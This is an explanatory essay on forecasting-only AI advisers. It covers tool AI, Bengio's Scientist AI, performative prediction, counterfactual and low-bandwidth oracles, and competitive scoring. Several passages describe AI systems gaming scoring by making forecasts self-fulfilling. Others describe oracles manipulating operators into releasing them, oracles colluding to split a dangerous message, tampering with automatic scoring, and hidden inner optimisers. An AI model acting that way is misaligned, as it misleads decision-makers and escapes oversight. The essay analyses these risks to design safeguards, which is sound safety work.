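A council that uses a language model to help choose a policy needs a forecast for each option. In the simplest design for an AI adviser, people list the options, the AI forecasts the results of each, and people pick one. The design is appealing because the AI never has to decide what to do. But many computer programs plan by forecasting the result of each option and taking the best, so it isn't obvious how much people gain by doing part of the work themselves.

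### Karnofsky's map program

In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained why in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He complained, among other things, that the institute ignored the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI.

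Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings and get another. An agent would make the same kind of calculation and then carry out the highest-scoring action itself. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the action if they can separate it from the calculation, and that they could do this with nearly all modern software.

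Karnofsky preferred tools because he thought complex plans usually fail without feedback. He put the chance of disaster from a vastly powerful AI agent above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked its goals. With a tool, people could examine the reasoning and test a suggestion before relying on it. Some people objected that an AI would have to act to collect the data it needed for scoring. Karnofsky answered that a tool would treat its data as fixed, but could recommend collecting more and explain why.

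Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Karnofsky had sketched a program that predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores it and reports the winner. Yudkowsky noted that even Google Maps doesn't check every route. For a problem like curing a disease, nobody can list every action, so the program has to generate candidates, and which ones it generates depends on its inner workings as well as its goal. Generating them can also be very hard. Researchers took 15 years to prove that some positions of a Rubik's Cube need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer.

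Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check a tool's answers. If it proposed a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer, they couldn't verify that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers might then reward the tool for plans that people understand, or for the results of its answers, which creates new problems. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain, and the patient dies by suicide, which eliminates the disease at no cost.

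These objections apply mainly to a tool that invents its own plans. If the flood council writes eight schemes, the AI can rate all eight, and the council understands them because it wrote them. But the council gives up much of what made Karnofsky's tool attractive, which is that it could suggest plans the council hadn't thought of, as a map program suggests new routes.

### The Scientist AI

The most developed plan for an AI that only forecasts is Scientist AI, from a group led by Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio. Karnofsky had expected tools to be the default, but by 2025 the leading companies were concentrating on agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI as an alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

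Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and a wide range of possible actions. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals, and its only action would be to give probabilities. One part, the world model, would propose theories to explain the data. The other, the inference machine, would take a question and a possible answer and estimate the probability that the answer is right. The system would keep no memory between questions. Someone could ask it whether emissions would fall if a city closed its centre to cars, and then ask about other policies, but a person would have to think of each policy.

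Bengio launched a non-profit called LawZero in June 2025 to build the system, with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). Canada and Germany later pledged C$150 million and €100 million, respectively, to a joint project around it (TVN24, *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*). In the summer of 2026 the group published a formal argument for the system's safety, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper calls the forecasting part the Predictor and sets two main requirements for its training.

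The training data must separate facts from claims. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the example of Ptolemy's false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The developers would record as a fact that Ptolemy wrote this and leave the Predictor to estimate whether the claim is true. This is meant to stop the system from simply repeating what people say.

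The other requirement is that training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its forecasts. A company would break this rule by keeping whichever version's advice had led to the best results, or by rewarding the AI with a share in the outcome, as Oesterheld and Conitzer's scheme does with its adviser. Separate code, which people can audit, decides what to do with the forecasts. It includes a guardrail that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the probability of harm too far above what it would be with no answer.

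The system is still at an early stage. Bengio and colleagues specify what the data preparation must achieve but do not provide a finished method for it, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way.

### Eight options or a million

A simple chess program that looks one move ahead lists the legal moves, rates the position after each one, and plays the move with the highest rating. If the flood council always builds the scheme with the best forecast, the council and the AI together work the same way. The council lists the schemes and builds the top-rated one, while the AI supplies the ratings. Rating the options is therefore one part of one-step planning, and a council that follows the ratings automatically adds no judgement of its own after it has written the list.

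The planner's power depends on the length of the list. We can measure it in bits of selection, the number of times we'd have to halve the list to get down to one option. Eight options take three halvings, or 3 bits, and a million take about 20. An AI that writes a 200-word plan is choosing from a far larger set. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English text carries roughly one bit per letter, which would make the plan a choice of about 1,000 bits.

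At ten minutes per option, a person needs 80 minutes to read eight options, about four working weeks to read 1,000, and about 80 working years to read a million. Choosing one option from a list that someone has read in full therefore involves no more than about 10 bits of selection, unless a large staff shares the reading.

Follow-up questions get around this limit. Suppose the council picks the best of eight schemes, asks about eight ways to pay for it, picks the best of those, and continues like this for five rounds in all. With only 40 forecasts, it has chosen one of 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 possible plans, which is 15 bits of selection. The council has searched a tree of options, as a chess program does when it looks several moves ahead. It has pruned the tree heavily, because it never looked at any plan that began with the seven schemes it rejected in the first round.

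While people write each round of options and read the answers, the search is slow and they can stop it. A program that wrote the options, asked the questions and carried out the top-rated option would remove both limits. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent in roughly this way, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. So the forecaster's design does not by itself prevent it from becoming part of an agent, because that also depends on whoever controls the questions.

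### Asking what the successful town did

A forecaster can also produce plans without any list if the user reverses the question. Instead of asking how likely success is after each option, the user asks, "Given that it went well, what had we done?" Researchers call this planning as inference, because it turns the search for a plan into an ordinary question about probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

P(plan | success) = P(success | plan) × P(plan) / P(success).

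The forecaster's answer therefore favours plans that often work and plans that people often choose. Suppose that towns like the council's have three ways of dealing with floods, and that success means no flooded homes in ten years:

| Plan | Share of towns that choose it | Chance of success | Share of successful towns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the wall | 60% | 90% | 65% |
| Create a meadow | 38% | 70% | 32% |
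| Move the houses | 2% | 99% | 2% |

If someone asked the forecaster what a successful town had done, the answer would usually be that it had raised its wall. Moving the houses works more often, so this isn't the best advice. But the answer would occasionally be that the town had moved its houses, even though nobody had listed that option.

The forecaster is more likely to name the better plan when the user describes a less likely success. If the user says that forty towns all copied the same scheme, that their floods were independent, and that no home flooded in any of them, the wall has a weight of 0.60 × 0.90⁴⁰, or about 0.009, and moving the houses has a weight of 0.02 × 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.013. The forecaster would then answer about 60% of the time that the towns had moved the houses. As the described success becomes less likely, the forecaster has to search harder for a plan that could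 explain it. A success that had a one-in-a-million chance can produce up to 20 bits of selection, as much as choosing the best of a million rated options.

Bengio and colleagues recognised this danger, saying that if people ask for plans, sampling the probable ones might mimic reward maximisation even though nobody has given the system a reward. They also worry about loopholes when a goal is hard to satisfy. In the flood example, removing all the homes is the most reliable way to ensure that none flood, so a user who asked for success in 1,000 towns might get a plan to demolish the towns.

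The reversed question also has the same fault as the conditional markets. The answer reflects what tends to accompany success, so it may describe what rich towns do, or what a town did during a dry decade when any scheme would have worked.

The factual-only rule still lets users start from a result and ask about the action. "If no home floods before 2037, will the council have moved the houses?" is a factual question with a clear resolution, and a user could ask the same thing about any number of plans. To prevent this, the rule would also have to require users to state an action and ask about its results, never the reverse. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a broader ban, under which the public could not ask how agents would behave. Their example of a banned question asks what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. Read strictly, the ban would also stop a minister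 from asking how drinks companies would respond to a sugar tax, and policy forecasts often depend on such questions.

### The optimiser's curse

Even forecasts that are right on average mislead people who always choose the best-looking option. Suppose ten flood schemes would each cost the town $20 million, and the forecaster's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of $3 million. The council will choose the scheme with the lowest estimate. The lowest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low, so the chosen scheme will seem to cost about $15.4 million. With 1,000 schemes, the lowest estimate is on average 3.24 standard deviations too low, so the chosen scheme will seem to cost about $10.3 million, although it will still cost $20 million.

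The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimiser's curse in 2006. It doesn't mean that long lists are useless, because real options differ. If the true costs of the schemes also vary, with a standard deviation of $3 million around an average of $20 million, the result is less discouraging:

| Schemes rated | Forecast cost of the chosen scheme | Its true cost, on average |
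|---|---|---|
| 10 | $13.5 million | $16.7 million |
| 1,000 | $6.2 million | $13.1 million |

Choosing from the longer list gives a scheme that really is cheaper, but the disappointment also grows, from $3.2 million to $6.9 million. A council that compared the forecast with the cost of doing nothing might approve a scheme that wasn't worth building.

The standard correction moves each forecast towards the average, and moves less reliable forecasts further. Here the errors vary as much as the true costs, so the council should halve each forecast's distance from $20 million, which turns $6.2 million into $13.1 million. The correction can also change the ranking. Suppose an ordinary wall is forecast to cost $17 million, with a typical error of $1 million, and a floating barrier that no town has tried is forecast to cost $12 million, with a typical error of $6 million. The correction keeps 9/(9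 + 1), or 90%, of the wall's distance from the average, but only 9/(9 + 36), or 20%, of the barrier's. The corrected forecasts are $17.3 million for the wall and $18.4 million for the barrier, so the wall is the better choice.

In principle the AI should make this correction itself. The Scientist AI aims to produce forecasts with the lowest expected squared error, and such forecasts would already be moved towards the average by the right amount. But a forecaster learns the right amount through training, and the option that looks best on a very long list is often unlike those it trained on.

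Occasional blunders are more dangerous than ordinary errors. Suppose the forecaster wildly overrates one option in 10,000. A list of ten has a 0.1% chance of including such an option. A list of a million will include about 100, and one of them will almost certainly be rated highest. Bengio and colleagues argue that, with enough computation, the chance of meeting a question on which the Predictor is confident but the ideal answer is not confident will shrink towards zero. This is much less reassuring for someone who asks a million questions and acts on the most favourable answer than for someone who asks one, because choosing the most favourable answer tends to select the exceptions.

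### Who writes the list

A short list of human proposals limits both these errors and the harm a dishonest AI could do. If a council lists eight schemes it finds acceptable, false ratings can at worst make it choose the worst of the eight. This limit holds regardless of how the AI was trained or what is happening inside it, which makes it the strongest argument for the design.

Rating a list of options is a weaker safeguard when people use the adviser repeatedly. An AI with its own aim could influence 100 yes-or-no decisions in a row, for a total of 100 bits of selection, and each choice might look reasonable. An official who picks from acceptable options every week for two years could arrive at a policy that nobody would have put on the first list. The Scientist AI's lack of memory between questions should make this steering harder, but a user who includes earlier decisions in each question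 restores some of that memory.

Short lists also leave out good ideas. Bengio and colleagues face a similar problem with scientific theories, because nobody can search them all. They would give the system every theory that human scientists have already proposed, so that it misses none of those. A council could likewise ask for forecasts on every flood scheme that any town has tried. Cheap AI forecasts would make this affordable, and the council would need to read only the ten schemes with the best forecasts. People would have proposed every option, but the council would understand only the ones it read. It would also have to correct the forecasts for those ten to account for the length of the full list.

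Another AI could write the options instead. Fornasiere and colleagues include this division in the Scientist AI itself, where a generator proposes hypotheses and arguments and a neutral estimator judges how probable they are. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, and that the generator can sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, provided the system can evaluate them impartially. They compare this to systems in which a simple, trustworthy program checks proofs from a powerful but untrusted source.

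The comparison is less convincing for policies than for proofs. A correct proof checker never accepts a false proof, however many it checks, but a forecaster makes errors. A generator that tries a million plans and submits the one with the best rating will find plans that the forecaster overrates, even if it isn't designed to, and one that learns from its past ratings will find them faster. People are also less likely to notice what is wrong with a plan they didn't write. If an AI has to write the options, it seems safer to ask for a few dozen, discard any that people can't understand, and only then ask for forecasts, so that the generator has no ratings to optimise against.

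Bengio and colleagues describe an intermediate case, a generator that proposes scientific experiments. The more an experiment would reduce uncertainty between competing theories, the more likely the generator would be to propose it. A guardrail would screen out dangerous experiments, and people would carry out the rest. The generator does optimise something, but its goal is narrow, and people would see the results after each round.

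They also propose that the guardrail could reject questions whose premise is extremely improbable, because forecasts become unstable there and a clever system might exploit this. This would protect users from some strange answers about untried policies, but it would leave them without any forecast for the options they know least about.

### Whether a good forecaster has to plan

A deeper objection to the design is that a good forecaster must also be able to plan. To predict a grandmaster's next move, it has to be able to find good moves. To predict the effect of a sugar tax, it has to work out what drinks companies would do to protect their profits, such as changing recipes, raising the price of other drinks or lobbying for exemptions. The better the companies are at planning, the better the forecaster has to be at it too.

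Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor will model planning and deception by others, which they distinguish from choosing its own answers to bring something about. The distinction is sound, since a detective can work out how a burglar would enter a house without planning to burgle it. But people can still use the Predictor's ability to model planning and deception by asking it the reversed question. This is another reason to restrict which questions people may ask, rather than rely only on training.

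A forecaster can't consider everything, so it must also choose what to consider. In the 2026 design, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might be relevant to a question. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is, and the system averages over them. This is a search, but training steers it towards statements that help explain the data, and no step checks whether the final answer had good effects in the world.

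The remaining worry is that training might accidentally produce a hidden planner with its own goals, which AI safety researchers call an inner optimiser. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to think this unlikely. First, their method gives shorter theories higher probability, so each extra bit needed to describe a hidden goal halves the theory's probability. Second, a hidden planner would use computation that the system needs for accurate forecasts.

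The first reason depends on how long the extra description has to be. A forecaster that can already plan on behalf of companies and governments has a general planning ability, and directing that ability at a new goal might add few bits to the description. The second reason is weak if the hidden planner is idle most of the time. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research.

Their 2026 argument tries to avoid guessing what goes on inside the network. It compares the Predictor that training produces with all the others that fit the data equally well. The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most

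*C* × *R*,

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of accuracy, counted before training, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. If one in a billion equally accurate Predictors were dangerous, and training made them at most 1,000 times more common, the chance would be no more than one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to stay small because training never rewards a Predictor for its effects on the world. They argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers. If a harmful plan needed 30 separate false assurances of safety, and a random Predictor gave each one with a probability of one in ten, only one in 10³⁰ would give all 30. This calculation holds only if the errors are independent. A single gap in the data, such as a missing fact about a chemical, could make all 30 answers wrong. The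 guarantee excludes such gaps, along with honest mistakes and deliberate misuse.

Nobody has yet measured *C* and *R* for a working system, so the theorem is useful mainly because it identifies what researchers would have to measure. It covers only one Predictor at a time, and the group leaves open whether the guarantee holds when several interact. A council that asked one Predictor to write its options and another to rate them would therefore not have this guarantee.

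## An AI forecaster whose answer changes the outcome

Bengio and colleagues forbid any training that rewards the Scientist AI for the effects of its forecasts, because people can change an outcome by acting on a forecast. If a trusted AI system forecasts that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Even a system that only answers questions can influence events this way, and if its developers reward accuracy, it may score better by making events easier to predict.

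*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes two designs to prevent this. The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. The low-bandwidth oracle can only pick from a short list of answers that its users have judged safe.

### When the honest forecast scores worst

Suppose an AI publishes a probability *q* that a company will go bankrupt this year. Lenders and suppliers read it, and a gloomy forecast makes them less willing to deal with the company. Let *f*(*q*) be the chance of bankruptcy once they have read the forecast. An honest forecast must match the chance that it produces, so *q* = *f*(*q*). Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point, and here it is a self-fulfilling forecast. Suppose that

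*f*(*q*) = 0.2 + 0.6*q*.

The only honest forecast is then 50%, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. The expected Brier penalty is (*q* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*). The first term measures how inaccurate the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the outcome is.

| Forecast | Actual chance of bankruptcy | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
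| 25% | 35% | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast has the highest penalty. A forecaster that minimised its penalty would answer 0% or 100%, because either answer makes the company's fate easier to predict, even though both are wrong by 20 points. The penalty is the same for both, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer saving the company to ruining it. In this example, the honest forecast would have the lowest penalty only if each point in the forecast moved the actual chance by less than half a point.

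Whether training would teach an AI to do this depends on the method. An AI that learns only from past events can't improve its score by changing them. If developers published an AI's forecasts and kept correcting them towards the observed frequency of bankruptcy, a first forecast of 90% would become 74%, then 64%, then 59%, and would settle at 50%. But if they ran several versions and kept the one with the lowest penalty, they would end up with one that answers 0% or 100%. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists this kind of selection among the ways a forecaster could learn to influence outcomes without anyone intending it. Another is for the system itself to search for the answer with the best expected score.

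Some situations have several honest forecasts. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts a run on a bank. They give a formula for the readers' reaction under which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. Forecasting that a run is certain would make its chance about 95%, for an expected penalty of 0.054, while an honest forecast of 10% has an expected penalty of 0.09. A forecaster that minimizes its expected penalty would therefore announce that a run is certain, even though the bank would probably have survived the 10% forecast.

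In other situations, no forecast stays accurate once people act on it. In Hudson's example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. Some patients have a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% lowers their risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so no number can be right. The forecaster gets the lowest penalty by forecasting exactly 70%, which denies these patients the care that would save most of them.

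### What retraining and scoring rules can guarantee

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a forecast performative if it influences the outcome it describes. Their example is a bank that thinks a borrower is risky and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They distinguish two goals for a forecasting model. A performatively stable model is the best one for the data that appear after people have reacted to it, so retraining on those data doesn't change it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest penalty of all models when each is scored on the data that appear after people have reacted to it.

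The stable and optimal forecasts can differ even when the forecast has only a weak influence on the outcome. In one of their examples, a coin's chance of heads is 0.6 + 0.2*q*, where *q* is the forecast. The stable forecast is 75%, which is honest because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The optimal forecast is 83%, although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the world doesn't react too sharply and the penalty is smooth and curves upward strongly enough. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. If any of the conditions for reaching a stable model fails, retraining may never settle. In the intensive care unit, for example, the forecast would keep swinging from one side of 70% to the other.

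Methods that look for stable models can also converge on the model with the highest expected penalty. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example, and retraining does the same with the bankruptcy forecast. This is a reason not to judge forecasters only by their average penalty. The honest 50% forecast scores badly because the outcome is uncertain, but a user should still prefer it to a wrong forecast with a better score.

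Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a different scoring rule could make an honest forecast score best. For every strictly proper rule, they found situations in which the best-scoring forecast isn't honest. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, it almost never is. For yes-or-no questions, if the designer knows a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, some scoring rule will bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the designer likes. They proved that no scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes. Even for yes-or-no questions, the rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, like paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half.

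They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes each. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it produced averaged 0.10. The cases were simple and artificial, so this shows only that the errors aren't always tiny. Prediction markets do better in their model. Prices come close to an honest forecast if each trader has little influence on them.

Another solution is to remove the part of the forecaster's penalty that comes from unpredictability. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* suggests estimating that part and subtracting it. In the bankruptcy example, the penalty would then be 0.04 for a forecast of 0% and zero for the honest 50%. The estimate needs at least two results for each action that people take after the forecast. That is possible for a hospital that treats many similar patients,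 but not for a country that adopts a policy once. So far the only tests have used synthetic data.

Developers must also be careful about whose reactions they learn from. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that learns from its existing users and then makes predictions for everybody. In the worst case, the predictions come true among the users but fail in the wider population, so the developers' data make the model look better than it is. The researchers find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, and illustrate their results with real data on job training assigned with the help of predictions.

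### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle doesn't need a special scoring rule. It works in four steps:

1. A user asks about something that a machine can check later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle writes its answer, and a random draw decides whether to erase it. Suppose the chance of erasure is 1%.
3. If the draw spares the answer, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then does anyone read the answer.
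4. If the draw erases the answer, no one ever reads it. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits for the result, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best by forecasting what will happen in that case. Suppose the company has a 40% chance of bankruptcy when no forecast appears. The oracle will answer 40%. If people read that, the chance rises to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 44%, so the published answer is slightly wrong. But the oracle gains nothing by pushing the company towards failure or survival.

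The design also removes the oracle's motive to manipulate the people who run it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the oracle is extremely intelligent and at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. The oracle has already shut down without a reward by the time people read its answer, so it gains nothing by writing the dangerous one. This argument fails if the oracle can tamper with the automatic scoring system.

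In a demonstration of the method, a small neural network was trained to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have made 6 made 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. During training, the error fell to zero on erased predictions, which nobody read, but not on published ones. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5), but the network never learned to make it because it was trained only on the erased predictions.

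The difference between what happens when people read a forecast and what happens when they don't is useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that we want an oracle's forecasts of future dangers to be self-negating. If a flood forecast persuades a town to lay sandbags and the water stays out, ordinary scoring penalises the forecaster for a warning that worked. A counterfactual oracle avoids this penalty because the answers people read are not scored.

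However, the design provides little feedback. With a 1% chance of erasure, a thousand questions produce about ten scored answers, and a ten-year forecast would take ten years to score. Users must also accept losing an occasional answer, even an urgent one. If they respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first can anticipate this and forecast what happens when people read the second oracle's answer.

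Two later proposals avoid these losses by making the erasure imaginary. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that users could ask the Scientist AI for a forecast on the assumption that its answer will be deleted at once. A second copy could then assess whether revealing the answer would do harm. They warn that if the assumption contradicts the training data, any probability might count as a valid answer. Imaginary erasures also don't show what happens when people really go without the forecast, so users have less evidence that the system has interpreted the assumption correctly.

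### Answers from a short list

People always read the low-bandwidth oracle's answer, so its safety depends on the list of answers it can choose from. The strictest version that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe allows only "yes" or "no", much like Armstrong's earlier remedy. With a longer list, the users must be sure that no entry is dangerous. The oracle must also receive its reward for each question separately. Otherwise it could gain reward by giving a series of harmless-looking answers that add up to something dangerous.

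Their example asks which company on a list will have the best-performing shares over the next week. The oracle earns 1 if its choice comes first, 0 if it comes last, and something in between otherwise. It can still win by naming a company that investors will rush to buy because of its answer. They therefore recommend only questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle answers. A list with one large company far ahead of its rivals might meet this test, but a list of ten obscure companies would fail it if a mention by the oracle could send any of them to the top.

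The design also extends to choices that are hard to judge afterwards, such as which research project to fund. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its pick did. The comparison stops the oracle from earning credit when every project does well. But the oracle would still be rewarded if its project did better because being picked attracted better staff.

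Users may also be tempted to combine short answers. Suppose a question has 1,024 possible answers, but the users trust only five-bit messages, which allow 32. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check the first half before running the second oracle. Otherwise, the two oracles could each supply half of a dangerous message and share the benefits.

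### Setting two forecasters against each other

Hudson's solution uses at least two forecasters and gets a forecast for every option. In the intensive care example, the hospital would ask for the risk of death with extra care and without it, then choose the option with the lower risk. A single forecaster would have the same motive to lie as the flood council's forecaster. If it claimed that the risk with extra care was 95%, the hospital would withhold the care, and the forecaster's expected penalty would fall from 0.16 to 0.09.

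Suppose two forecasters compete, and each one's score is its rival's penalty minus its own. If the hospital withholds care and both correctly forecast the patient's death, each scores zero. Making the death more predictable lowers both penalties equally, so neither forecaster benefits.

The hospital also uses the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option. If one forecaster claims a 95% risk with extra care and the other honestly says 20%, the patient gets the care. The liar's expected penalty is 0.72 and the honest forecaster's is 0.16, so the liar loses 0.56 and the honest forecaster gains the same amount. If both lie, either can gain by switching to the truth. A forecaster also can't gain by exaggerating the merits of a bad option, since the hospital would choose that option and the exaggeration would count against the forecaster.

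Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the same facts, then in every equilibrium the decision-maker chooses the best option and receives an honest forecast for it. An equilibrium is a set of forecasts in which no forecaster could profit by changing theirs alone. Forecasts for the rejected options may still be wrong, though not drastically, because another forecaster could profit by getting the decision-maker to choose a badly misjudged option. A decision-maker who wants honest forecasts for other options can sometimes choose among them at random. This random choice can exclude unacceptable options, whereas dividing each score by the probability that its option is chosen requires some chance of choosing every option.

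The decision-maker doesn't have to write down what it values to get this result, as it would if it paid an adviser a share of the outcome. Hudson also proves that no other symmetric scoring rule can do this, where a symmetric rule gives no option, outcome or forecaster special treatment. He concludes that honesty of this kind is unlikely to arise by accident.

He tested the idea on neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, deliberately rewarding them in training for influencing the choice. Without competition, forecasts for the chosen action became very accurate, but forecasts across all the actions got worse and the user's results stopped improving early. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results improved. In a second experiment, competitive scoring also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned. When the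 competing forecasts differed slightly, it did this faster than removing the reward for manipulation.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a toy problem, and Hudson calls for tests on real data. The assumption that forecasters know the same facts is reasonable for two copies of one model. Copies can't raise their combined score by colluding, since their scores always add up to zero, but the proof doesn't cover copies that share some aim besides their scores.

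### Forecasts for a policy that people hear about

Asking for a separate forecast for each option removes one way a forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* illustrates this with Covid-19. If a government imposes social distancing when many cases are forecast, and so prevents them, but does nothing when few are forecast, any single forecast will be wrong. Separate forecasts for cases with and without distancing can both be right. But the paper proves that a correct set of forecasts is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the choice of action. Most policies don't meet that condition, because the public also reads the forecast and can react to it.

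The flood council's forecast total for the meadow was $11 million, including $6 million of damage, against $14 million for the wall. Suppose the $6 million is correct if nobody publishes a forecast, but builders put more houses on the low ground when the published figure is low. If the council publishes a damage figure of *d* million dollars, the expected damage becomes 15 − 0.5*d* million dollars.

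| Published damage forecast for the meadow | Damage that follows | Total cost of the meadow |
|---|---|---|
| None | $6 million | $11 million |
| $6 million | $12 million | $17 million |
| $10 million | $10 million | $15 million |

A counterfactual oracle would answer $6 million, and the council would dig the meadow and pay $17 million. The honest forecast for a town that reads it is $10 million, which would have sent the council to the wall. The council could avoid the problem by keeping the forecast secret, but it would then have to ask voters to trust a decision without showing them the reason. (As with forecasts that help a central bank hit its target, the response to a forecast becomes part of what it has to predict.)

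A vague option causes a similar problem. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each restaurant without specifying what they would order. By predicting an unenjoyable meal, a forecaster could lead the diner to order something cheap, which would help the prediction come true. Policies usually leave far more undecided than a choice of restaurant does. A forecast that a new tax will raise little money might lead a minister to hire few inspectors, which would keep revenue low.

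Erasure is also awkward for policies because somebody has to carry them out after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased. The flood council would therefore have to build one of its schemes without having seen the forecasts, and choose it by tossing a coin so that its confidential survey couldn't distort the forecasts. If the chance of erasure were 1%, the coin toss would cost the town about $15,000 on average, because half the time it would pick the scheme that costs $3 million more. The forecasts would then describe each scheme's effects, but still only in a town that had read no forecast.

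Erasing an oracle's answers before anyone reads them cannot test its advice. Suppose a minister asks an oracle to write a plan for reforming schools and to forecast the exam results if the government follows it. If the answer is erased, nobody can follow the plan, so the only results available for scoring are those of whatever the government does instead.

In Bengio and colleagues' newer approach, the Predictor treats publishing a forecast as one more action and estimates what would happen after each forecast the system might publish. Separate code then looks for a forecast that would match the outcome if published. In the meadow example, that forecast would be $10 million. If several forecasts would match, as in the bank-run example, the code chooses between them using explicit rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the safest.

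All three bank-run forecasts are honest, so choosing 10% because a bank run is harmful is a judgement about what ought to happen. Most people would accept that judgement, and the people who wrote the rule can see it, but limiting the AI to factual questions doesn't remove the need for it. If no forecast matches its consequences, the code may publish the one with the smallest error. In the intensive care unit that would be 70%, which leads to a 90% risk of death and so is off by 20 points, while any higher forecast is off by at least 50. The system's separate check for harm would have to block the 70% forecast.

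### Forecasters that read each other's answers

Erasing an oracle's answer protects against its influence only if no other oracle's answer takes its place. Suppose two credit agencies each run a counterfactual oracle on the bankruptcy question, and each decides independently at random whether to erase its answer. When one agency erases its answer, lenders nearly always still read the other's. Each oracle is therefore rewarded in a world that has reacted to the other's answer.

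If the second oracle forecasts 40%, the best answer for the first is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4, or 44%. The second oracle's best answer is then 46%, the first's is then 48%, and so on up to 50%. Both oracles end up giving the self-fulfilling forecast, although each is rewarded only for answers that nobody read. With the bank-run formula, the same process leads to 10% if it starts below 60%, and to 90% if it starts above. No one has rewarded either oracle for causing a bank run, and neither agency would find a fault in its own oracle.

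The agencies could solve this by sharing a single draw that erased both answers together. But every other influential forecaster, including newspapers and betting markets, would have to join, and competitors would have a reason to break the agreement whenever an erasure left customers without an answer. Hudson's competitive scoring wouldn't help, because it assumes that one decision-maker scores all the forecasters against each other. Bengio and colleagues leave the case of several interacting Predictors to future work, so none of these designs would give a guarantee to a government that consulted AI systems from different companies.
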